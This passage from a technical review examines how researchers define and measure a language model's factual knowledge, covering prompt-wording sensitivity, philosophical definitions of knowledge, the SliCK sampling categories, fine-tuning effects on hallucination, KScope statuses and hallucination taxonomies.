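For the median model, that share was 6% on SimpleQA, where every model failed most questions in all wordings. It was 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 55% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Which of two models knows more can also depend on whether the definition requires a correct answer in "every" wording or only in "some" wording. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average accessibility on MMLU. But LLaMA-3's chance of answering correctly in all of five wordings was 10.0 points higher than LLaMA-3.1's, while its chance of answering correctly in at least one of the five was 9.3 points lower.

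Measuring the share of wordings on which a model succeeds also lets us test, within limits, whether it lacks a piece of knowledge. If the model fails on ten wordings drawn at random from a stated source, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on less than about 26% of the wordings from that source. If it fails on 300, the upper bound falls to about 1%. The bound never reaches zero, and it applies only to that source. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written versions only approximate how real users phrase questions.

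The range of wordings matters just as much when a definition requires a correct answer under every wording. *PROOF* (2026) kept each fact, its answer options and the correct label fixed and changed only the text around them. An instruction to be concise lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by 26.5 points and raised that of Granite 3.3 8B by 14.8. Hostile wordings, such as a prompt containing a false hint, did more damage. Under the worst of them, Mistral-Nemo lost 79% of the answers it had originally got right. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* treats answers lost to misleading context as prompt-sensitive knowledge, so it seems to count hostile prompts among the wordings. If it does, some models have hardly any prompt-agnostic knowledge, more because misleading prompts easily change their answers than because of what they have stored. A definition should specify which wordings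 it admits, and exclude those that hint at the correct answer or argue against it.

### The class with no members

The survey's fourth class has a different defect, which more testing can't fix. The survey defines its universe as the knowledge "known to human" and the fourth class as the part of that universe that people don't know. Nothing can meet both conditions, so the class is empty.

The survey's text says that Q, the set of question-answer pairs, must be non-empty for a model-specific unknown, but the formula leaves this out. Nobody knows the number of planets in the universe, so Q is empty for that question. Any statement about every member of an empty set is trivially true, because there is no member that could make it false. The number of planets therefore meets the formula's condition for a model-specific unknown. It also meets the condition for prompt-agnostic knowledge, which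 would mean that the model knows the number in every tested wording.

A fairly simple fix is to define the universe as a set of questions, whether or not people can answer them, and to give each question a set of wordings and a set of accepted answers. The question of how many planets exist would then have many wordings and no accepted answer. A question would need at least one accepted answer and one tested wording to count as prompt-agnostic, prompt-sensitive or model-specific unknown. The fourth class would contain questions with no accepted answer on a given date.

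This still doesn't cover knowledge that a model has and people don't. The survey generally assumes that models have no such knowledge, though its limitations section allows for exceptions. That section also acknowledges that the survey never formally defines knowledge itself.

### What philosophers ask for beyond a correct answer

The formulas above don't account for why a model gives the correct answer, or whether that answer is consistent with its other answers. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge from epistemology to language models.

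The simplest is knowledge as true belief, which they take from Crispin Sartwell. It is stricter than it sounds, because Sartwell holds that a belief can exist only within a system of beliefs. In the version for models, a model knows a true claim *p* if it meets three conditions:

1. The model has high confidence in *p*, compared with the alternatives.
2. For every claim that follows from *p*, the model believes that claim too.
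3. The model believes nothing that implies that *p* is false.

Using a model's confidence to measure its beliefs is an assumption. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested whether models' confidence follows the rules of Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a probability. Confidence fell when the prompt included irrelevant evidence, which shouldn't change a belief.

The second definition, justified true belief, drops the conditions about other claims and requires a justification. For a model, this could be a correct chain of reasoning or a training document that states the fact. Fierro and colleagues questionably attribute this definition to Robert Nozick. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that Nozick's 1981 account sets subjunctive conditions, which concern what would happen if things were different. Roughly, someone who knows a claim wouldn't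 believe it if it were false. Reynolds's own distinction shows why this condition is awkward for models. A model trained on text inherits the corrections people made before its training, but later changes in the world can't affect its answers unless it has a live source of information. If Toledo District got a new capital tomorrow, a model without tools would still name Punta Gorda.

A justified belief can be true by luck. In a well-known example, a man mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep, and so believes there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers would deny that he knows there is a sheep there. Linda Zagzebski's virtue definition excludes such cases by requiring that the person reach the truth because of an intellectual virtue, such as care for the truth. Fierro and colleagues translate this as a true belief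 whose cause in the model is "motivated only by truthfulness".

The fourth definition comes from Timothy Williamson, who argues that knowledge can't be analysed into belief plus something else. For a model, this would require a separate store of known claims. Nobody had found one, and if the store is everything the model outputs, knowing a claim is the same as asserting it. The fifth, based on J. L. Austin, is a looser version of true belief. It requires only that the model probably believes the relevant claims that follow from *p*. In an appendix, Fierro and colleagues suggest 0.95 as a possible threshold for "probably".

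Llama-3-8B-Instruct counts as knowing that platypuses are mammals under two of the three definitions tested. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model fails the test for true belief. It passes the test for justified true belief because it gave a sound explanation when asked to go step by step. It also passes the test based on Austin, because most mammals don't lay eggs.

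The failure reflects a problem with the definition more than a gap in Llama's knowledge. Many people who know about platypuses would also answer that mammals don't lay eggs, and Llama wrote in its step-by-step explanation that platypuses lay eggs "instead of giving birth to live young like most other mammals". No finite test can confirm the condition about every implied claim, and one careless answer refutes it. The condition about every wording has the same weakness. Austin's version fixes this by requiring only a high share of the implied claims in a stated range, much as accessibility does for wordings.

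Luck is harder to test for. Fierro and colleagues suggest checking whether the model can distinguish reliable from unreliable training data, or looking inside the network for differences between recalling and guessing. They also mention a partial method from Biran and colleagues, who discard facts that a model still gets right when critical parts of the question are missing. Putting an invented plant into the prompt about indigo works on the same principle. The model's explanation of its answer or action may also help, but only as evidence against knowledge. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes cases in which a model acted correctly but explained its action incorrectly, and classes them as luck.

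### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 volunteers, recruited mainly through academic mailing lists. Of these, 50.4% called themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. The respondents rated a short statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" a rating of 1 or 2.

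| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue (Zagzebski) | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions (Austin) | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The virtue definition did best among philosophers and tied for first among computer scientists, but researchers are furthest from being able to test it on a model. Austin's definition, which Fierro and colleagues consider closest to current practice, did poorly. The wording of the statements may partly explain these results. The statement for Austin's definition used the word "useful", which some respondents may have taken too literally, and the one for true belief didn't mention implied claims.

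When asked whether large language models have knowledge now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people thought the models could have knowledge in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). Few rejected the idea of non-human knowledge in general, though that question also covered animals. The respondents were a small group of volunteers surveyed in 2024, so the results are better evidence that the two fields disagree than of how much they disagree.

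The dispute has continued. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Yildirim and Paul, who credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions, with Goddu and colleagues, who argue that models don't know anything in the human sense. Both sides could accept the results of a test of wordings and thresholds, because it measures how dependably a model produces an answer, which can be done without deciding whether the model understands it.

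## Grading knowledge by repeated sampling

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times, without rewording it, and count the correct answers to measure how dependably the model produces them. The best-known scheme of this kind is SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues introduced it in 2024, when they used PaLM 2-S to study whether teaching a model new facts makes it worse at recalling old ones. They had to label nearly 100,000 questions by how reliably the model could already answer them.

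### From 170 answers to four categories

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of template questions about Wikidata facts. For each template, such as "What is the capital of X?", the researchers drew ten random sets of four example questions with answers, which makes ten prompts per question. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, with every token drawn from the 40 most probable. Exact match decided which answers were correct. This gives two estimated rates of correctness:

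- Greedy rate = correct greedy answers ÷ 10
- Sampled rate = correct sampled answers ÷ 160

The rules for the four categories are below, with an example of each from the study and its share of EntityQuestions.

| Category | Greedy rate | Sampled rate | Example and gold answer | Some of the model's answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 1 | any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
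| MaybeKnown | between 0 and 1 | any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan, Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | above 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | film director, actor, musician, journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas | 36% |

Suppose a model answers a question incorrectly in all 10 of its greedy answers but correctly in 4 of its 160 sampled answers. The rates of correct answers are 0 and 0.025, so the question is WeaklyKnown. It would be MaybeKnown if one greedy answer had been correct, and Unknown if none of the 170 answers had been.

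The sampled answers count only if every greedy answer is wrong, so a higher category doesn't always mean a better chance of a correct answer. A question with no correct greedy answers and 60 correct samples is WeaklyKnown, while one with a single correct greedy answer and 5 correct samples is MaybeKnown. Gekhman and colleagues gave greedy answers priority on the principle that a model should produce a known answer consistently.

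The shares also vary widely by type of question. In the training data, 5% of questions about which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of questions about where a person was born.

### What the categories predict

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, taken from a single category or from all four in their natural proportions. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew. The researchers tested it at two points. Early stopping is the point where accuracy on a separate development set peaks, which took 5 to 10 passes through the training data. Convergence came after 50 passes, when the model reproduced every training answer. These are the percentages of test questions it got right:

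| Training examples | All questions, convergence | All questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown, early stopping | MaybeKnown, early stopping | WeaklyKnown, early stopping | Unknown, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.0 | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.2 | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| WeaklyKnown | 35.4 | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Unknown | 25.8 | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
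| Natural mix | 41.8 | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

The categories predict accuracy well, since accuracy drops steeply from HighlyKnown to Unknown in every row. Even at convergence, no version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly. This is good evidence that the Unknown label is rarely given to facts the model could easily be brought to recall, although the labels and the test results both depend on exact-match grading.

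Surprisingly, training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best results. Training on HighlyKnown examples worked just as well for HighlyKnown questions but scored about ten points lower on MaybeKnown ones. Training on facts that a model recalls unreliably seems to improve its recall of such facts. A few such examples may be enough, because the natural mix did about as well with early stopping.

The model learned Unknown examples slowly, and they did harm only once it had learned them. At early stopping, it had learned most of the Known examples (the other three categories together) but few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. At convergence, the model did worse with the Unknown examples in its training set than with them removed, and the gap grew with their share of the set. After training to convergence on Unknown examples alone,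 it got only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions right, though before fine-tuning it had answered all of them correctly with every prompt.

A linear regression summarises the effect:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of Known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. The regression accounts for 86% of the variance in accuracy. If half of the training examples are Known, the regression predicts 40.6% accuracy once the model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned both halves. For this mix, the researchers measured 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. Both predictions are about 2.4 points too low, but the predicted drop of 4.2 points matches the measured one.

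The harm also spread to question types absent from the training set. For seven such types, the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0, with 95% of the variance explained. For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming the founders of companies.

Replacing the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented the drop. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% at both early stopping and convergence. But at early stopping it answered only 58.7% of the test questions, so it got about 36% of all test questions right, compared with 43.0% for the model that always answered.

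These results come from a single model, partly because labelling the questions took more than 15 million answers. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in Llama models. They prompted the models for each fact with 21 templates, sampled ten completions per template at temperature 0.7, and sorted the facts into five levels by the share of correct completions. After fine-tuning on 1,920 examples, LLaMA-3 8B averaged 57.5% on test questions from all five levels when the examples came from the middle level, 53.9% when they came from the top level, and 45.5% when they were facts the model had never completed correctly. More training data didn't help, and with never-correct examples the model scored 8.9 points lower after 1,920 examples than after 240.

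Chatbot training data ordinarily consists of long responses, which can mix known and unknown claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split such responses into single claims and tested whether Qwen3 4B could recall each one. They then fine-tuned the model on versions of the same responses that kept different claims, and had each of the three resulting models write short biographies. Evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies when all the factual claims in training had been known, 39.5% when half had been, and 39.1% when none had been. Going from half known to none therefore made almost no difference. Part of the benefit of training on known claims came from declining more often. The model trained this way declined 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the other two, although all three had seen the same number of refusals in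 training.

### Forgetting as an explanation of the harm

The 2024 study left open whether the model had lost the old facts or still had them but failed to produce them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and attributed the harm to forgetting. They labelled the questions with 20 prompts of three examples each, trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested them on HighlyKnown facts left out of the training set. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. When the training set contained only HighlyKnown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

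Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might pick up a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with old ones that it represents in a similar way. To tell these apart, they taught Qwen which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had plausible names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, the plausible names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4 points, however many the model learned. At 10,000 places, the losses were 10.3 points for plausible names, 7.2 and 3.8 for plausible names with one or two tokens replaced by code, and 2.1 for codes alone.

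This is strong evidence against a simple lack of memory capacity, because a million codes should take up about as much memory as a million names. It is weaker evidence against a guessing habit, because a model could learn to guess only about things that look like city names, which would produce the same pattern. But the researchers also found that learning plausible names changed the model's internal representations of the real places about twice as much as learning codes did, as one would expect from interference.

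They explain the interference by treating the network as a memory that links each subject's representation to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for every other place, in proportion to how much its representation overlaps with Bergadena's. Milan's overlaps a lot, so after enough such examples "Greece" can score higher than "Italy" for Milan. This happens sooner when the correct answer has a smaller lead. Accuracy should therefore fall more on facts that the model recalls less reliably, and it did. In the smallest model, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and 13 on HighlyKnown ones.

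Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 with self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. They acknowledge that "forgetting" may be too strong a word, because interference could block recall without erasing the fact. SliCK can't distinguish blocked facts from erased ones, since either can produce 170 wrong answers.

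### Missed answers and lucky guesses

A question can also be labeled Unknown by chance. If the sampled answers are independent and each has probability *p* of being correct, the probability that all 160 are wrong is (1 − *p*)¹⁶⁰.

| Chance of a correct answer per draw | Chance that all 160 are wrong | Chance of at least one correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 50 | 4% | 96% |
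| 1 in 100 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 in 200 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 2% |

Sampling an answer at least once with 95% probability takes about 300 draws if the answer has a probability of 0.01 per draw, and about 3,000 if it has a probability of 0.001. Even that many draws might not be enough, because a probe can rank the correct answer first when that answer never appears in 1,000 draws.

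The draws aren't independent, because each prompt is used for 16 of them. If the model recalls a fact in 20% of draws with one set of examples in twenty, and never with the others, the average probability is still 0.01. But the chance of missing the fact rises from 20% with independent draws to 61%, mostly because probably none of the ten prompts contains examples that work. Adding prompts therefore reduces this chance more than adding draws from the same prompt. Gekhman and colleagues found that when they used fewer than ten prompts, the fine-tuned model answered more of the supposedly Unknown questions correctly.

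HighlyKnown has the opposite problem. If a model recalls a fact with 90% of all possible prompts, it has only a 35% chance of recalling it with all ten sampled prompts. A fact labeled HighlyKnown in one run could therefore easily be labeled MaybeKnown in a second run with new examples.

The table also applies to lucky guesses. If a model has learned nothing about a village and picks one of 200 countries at random each time, it has a 55% chance of naming the right one at least once in 160 draws, which is enough for a grade of WeaklyKnown. With 50 plausible answers the chance is 96%, and with 10 a correct answer is practically certain. The counts look the same for a fact that surfaces once in 200 draws and a country picked at random out of 200.

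The study's example of WeaklyKnown could well be a lucky guess. The answers for Scott McGrew's occupation included film director, actor, musician and journalist, which are common occupations for people in Wikidata. The music results also suggest guessing. Only 3% of the questions about what type of music an artist plays were HighlyKnown, but 71% were MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown. A model that often answers "rock" will be right about many artists it has never learned about. It may also give that answer under greedy decoding, so a lucky guess can be classed as MaybeKnown, or even as HighlyKnown if the model answers "rock" with every prompt.

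One correction would be to ask the same question about invented people. If the model answers "journalist" as often for them as for Scott McGrew, its correct answers are no evidence that it knows anything about him. Counting a question as WeaklyKnown only if the gold answer clearly beats this baseline would remove many lucky guesses, but it would also miss facts that the model barely recalls.

### Temperature, grader and thresholds

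SliCK's sampling temperature of 0.5 makes rare answers much rarer. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. At temperature 1, Gemma's answer "Volvo", which has a probability of 0.012, has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 160 draws. At temperature 0.5, that chance is at most about 4% if a single token decides between "Volvo" and "BMW".

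*ECKGBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about online shopping, sampled five answers per question from Qwen-7B at temperatures from 0.01 to 0.5. As the temperature rose, the model answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer correctly every time. At 0.2, it answered 58.28% of the questions correctly at least once and 35.02% correctly every time.

By contrast, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found that temperature hardly mattered. Four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, answered 1,094 questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. The two findings are compatible because average accuracy can stay the same while answers to individual questions become less predictable. SliCK's categories depend on that predictability, since they sort questions by whether a model is always, sometimes or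 never right.

The choice of grader can matter even more. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) sampled five answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B and graded the same answers in three ways: by exact match, by ROUGE (which measures the overlap in wording) and with a judge. These are the shares of questions with no correct answer:

| Question set | Exact match | ROUGE | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
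| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 66.8% | 49.8% | 47.7% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 88.0% | 80.3% | 67.3% |
| SciQ (science) | 40.0% | 25.8% | 14.4% |

On samples from HaluEval and MedQA, the judge agreed with a human annotator on about 93% of the answers, while exact match agreed with the annotator on 63% for HaluEval and 71% for MedQA. Exact match is less of a problem for SliCK's short Wikidata answers. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that exact match had rejected, 90 were wrong, and the other 10 either paraphrased the gold answer or differed from it only in how specific they were.

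Switching to a judge wouldn't necessarily make the Unknown label more accurate, because a scheme that requires only one correct answer needs a very strict grader. SliCK grades 170 answers per question, and wrongly accepting one of them is enough to turn an Unknown question into a WeaklyKnown one. If all 170 were wrong and a judge accepted 1% of wrong answers at random, it would accept at least one 82% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because models often repeat the same wrong answer and a judge will tend to grade it the same way each time.

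A scheme could require more than one supporting answer before counting a claim as known. In the study by Becker and colleagues, another model writes five questions about each claim, and Qwen3 4B answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. By this rule, 79.4% of the factual claims were known. With the same answers, the share fell to 53.6% when the rule required two supporting answers on each of at least three questions, and rose to 84.7% when the original rule was changed to ignore contradictions.

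### Instruction-tuned and thinking models

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, adapted the scheme to the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept the ten prompts with four examples each but collected only one answer per prompt, and accepted any response that contained the gold answer or an alias of it. They had no WeaklyKnown category because it depends on the 160 extra samples in the original procedure. Of 21,036 facts from the DBpedia database, 13% were HighlyKnown (always right), 19% MaybeKnown (sometimes right) and 68% Unknown (never right). Some of the Unknown facts would probably have been WeaklyKnown with the extra samples.

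They used the categories to track how the model's knowledge of individual facts changed when they fine-tuned a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model. After training on ten Unknown facts alone, 24.5% of all facts had moved to a lower category and 2.1% to a higher one. Adding ten HighlyKnown facts for each Unknown one reduced the downward moves to 15.8% and raised the upward moves to 6.8%. Facts near the border between categories can move either way by chance from one run to the next, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why so many more moved down than up.

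With models that think before answering, the label also depends on whether thinking is on. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

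pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. One correct answer in 100, for example, gives a pass@10 of 10%.

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models, and the gap often widened as *k* increased. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of *k*. With thinking, the same model could therefore answer many questions that would count as Unknown after 100 draws without it. Most of these questions ask for a single fact, so the models were probably not just working out answers step by step. But pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes, and a model that tries different candidates while thinking may make more such guesses.

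The length of the thinking also affects results. When "Let me think" was repeated in place of real thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on SimpleQA Verified improved up to about 2,048 tokens and got steadily worse from 4,096 upwards. A SliCK label for a thinking model should therefore be reported with the thinking setting and token limit, as well as the prompts, temperature, number of samples and grader.

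## Sorting wrong answers by what lies behind them

SliCK labels a question Unknown when all 170 of a model's answers are wrong, whatever pattern they form. The four different states that the model gave as the location of Benedict, for example, look like guesses. A model can also alternate between two answers, give the same false answer almost every time, or fail under the researchers' wording but succeed under another. The remedy depends on the pattern, because a model that lacks a fact needs a document or more training, while a model that has it may only need a better prompt.

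### How far the wrong answers agree

The simplest way to divide the Unknown questions is to count how often the wrong answers repeat. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ask each question seven times, once with greedy decoding and six times with sampling. If any answer is correct, they use SliCK's three known categories. If none is, they measure the model's confidence:

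Confidence = number of times the most frequent answer appears ÷ number of answers

This splits Unknown into three categories:

- Unconfident Unknown: all the wrong answers differ.
- May Confident Unknown: some of them repeat, but not all are the same.
- Confident Unknown: the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

(Their own worked examples break the rule. Two lists of answers that they place in the unknown categories include the correct one, Jupiter, which should make the question known.)

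Fang and Tang asked seven models 3,000 questions from the HaluEval dataset without giving them any documents. The table lists the models from least to most accurate under greedy decoding. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | At least one correct answer | Unconfident Unknown | May Confident Unknown | Confident Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 19% | 21% | 54% | 7% |
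| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 10% | 51% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32% | 8% | 47% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 37% | 11% | 47% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 41% | 9% | 43% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 9% | 38% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 6% | 34% | 12% |

They conclude that stronger models are more assertive whether or not they are right. The last column supports this only loosely, since its values go up and down. The trend is a little clearer among the questions that a model never got right. Qwen2-0.5B gave the same false answer every time on about 9% of these, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23%. Some of these "false" answers may have been correct, because the grading used exact match, which rejects many correct answers on HaluEval. A model that always gives the right answer in an unexpected form would count as confidently wrong.

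The middle category is the largest for every model, but it is too broad to be very informative. It covers everything from one answer given twice to the same answer given six times out of seven, so it includes cases where a model splits its answers between two false ones. Pure guessing usually falls there too, because a model that picks at random from ten wrong answers has a 94% chance of repeating at least one in seven tries.

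*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses a stricter test for a stable false answer. The greedy answer must be wrong, and 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 must all have the same meaning as it. If a model gives the same false answer in 90% of samples, there is a 53% chance that all of six samples will give it and a 21% chance that all of 15 will. Whether an error counts as stable therefore depends on the number of samples, as the Unknown label does.

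### KScope's five statuses

Counting repeats ignores how the other answers are distributed. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, look instead at which answers a model favours. They define a set of "knowledge modes", answers that are equally probable and more probable than any answer outside the set. A question's status depends on the size of this set and on whether it includes the correct answer. With three options, there are five statuses:

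| Favoured answers | Correct answer among them | Correct answer not among them |
|---|---|---|
| One | consistent correct | consistent wrong |
| Two | conflicting correct | conflicting wrong |
| All three | absent | – |

A more common measure is entropy, which expresses how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Xiao and colleagues show that entropy can be the same whether a model's status is conflicting or consistent. If a model gives three options the probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, its status is conflicting, because two answers are tied as the most likely. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its status is consistent, because one answer is much more likely than the others. The entropy is about 1.37 bits in both cases. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

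Nobody can observe a model's true distribution over answers directly, and two sampled shares are rarely exactly equal. KScope therefore runs up to four statistical tests on a sample of responses, with a significance level of 0.05:

| Step | Hypothesis | If the test rejects it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invalid responses, such as refusals, are no more common than valid ones | absent | go to step 2 |
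| 2 | All options are equally probable | go to step 3 | absent |
| 3 | All options are equally probable, tested against the alternative that two tie ahead of the third | keep the best-fitting pair and go to step 4 | absent |
| 4 | The two remaining options are equally probable | consistent (correct or wrong) | conflicting (correct or wrong) |

Suppose 100 valid responses split 45–45–10. Step 2 rejects uniform guessing, step 3 drops the third option, and step 4 shows no significant difference between the other two, so the status is conflicting. A split of 60–20–20 also passes steps 2 and 3, which leave the leading option and one of the others. Step 4 shows that 60 is significantly more than 20, so the status is consistent. For questions with more options, step 3 repeats until two are left.

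Step 2 is the weak point. Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that it is true, but KScope calls the knowledge absent whenever the test fails to reject uniform guessing. Too few samples can therefore make knowledge appear absent when it isn't. With ten responses, a split of 7–2–1 doesn't differ significantly from uniform guessing (p = 0.09), so the status is "absent" even if the model was right seven times. With 100 responses and the same shares, the status would be "consistent correct".

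Xiao and colleagues use 100 responses per question, sampled at temperature 1 from 20 paraphrases. They chose these numbers because the statuses had stabilised at that point in a trial with Llama-3 8B on questions about cancer treatment. A weak preference can still go unnoticed, since a split of 40–30–30 would count as absent. A larger sample can also change a status from conflicting to consistent even when the proportions stay the same, as when a split of 50–40–10 becomes 500–400–100. Reports of a KScope status should therefore include the sample size.

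A second problem with "absent" is that step 1 also assigns it to any question with at least 59 invalid responses out of 100. If these responses are refusals, they may reflect caution rather than ignorance.

Because KScope pools the responses to all the paraphrases, it can't distinguish a model that gives mixed answers under every wording from one that always gives one answer under half the wordings and another under the rest. The tests also treat responses to the same paraphrase as independent, which can make a preference look more certain than it is.

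The study covered nine models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with and without supporting documents. Without documents, consistent statuses were more common than conflicting ones, and within each family the larger models had more consistent correct knowledge. When two answers competed, the correct one was usually among them. This is limited evidence of partial knowledge, because two of the three possible pairs include the correct answer.

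All the questions had three options, and the models reasoned step by step before choosing, so they could have found some answers by elimination. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options for the two general-knowledge datasets. KScope can also group sampled answers by meaning to handle open questions, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test this.

### Errors that another wording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, treat the effect of wording as the main distinction between errors. They take a question that a model has answered incorrectly and ask it again with paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings, none of which may add a hint. The full set of responses determines the label:

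- Semantic illusion: at least one response is correct.
- Expressed uncertainty: no response is correct, but the model declines or hedges at least once.
- Confabulation: every response is wrong, and the model never hedges.

"Semantic illusion" is a term from psychology. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory. Kim and colleagues define hallucinations as confident errors. They include both semantic illusions and confabulations, and exclude expressed uncertainty.

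They argue that researchers rarely make these distinctions. They audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40% counted any factual error as hallucination. The audit examined 31 papers in more depth. About 14 of these concluded that the model needed new knowledge, but about ten of the 14 had not checked whether a different prompt would fix the error. In a survey of 24 first authors of such papers, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. Nineteen thought it important whether a model lacks knowledge or misapplies it.

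To apply the labels, Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They ran each question with every combination of 30 paraphrases, three instructions that asked only for an answer, and five decoding settings, 450 in all. A second version of the test added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels, which agreed with those from all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Decoding settings affected the labels less than the wording of the answers. Llama produced identical text across settings only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. More paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit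 on the share of errors that no prompt could correct.

The labels were much less stable when the instructions changed. These are the shares of errors with ten paraphrases:

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

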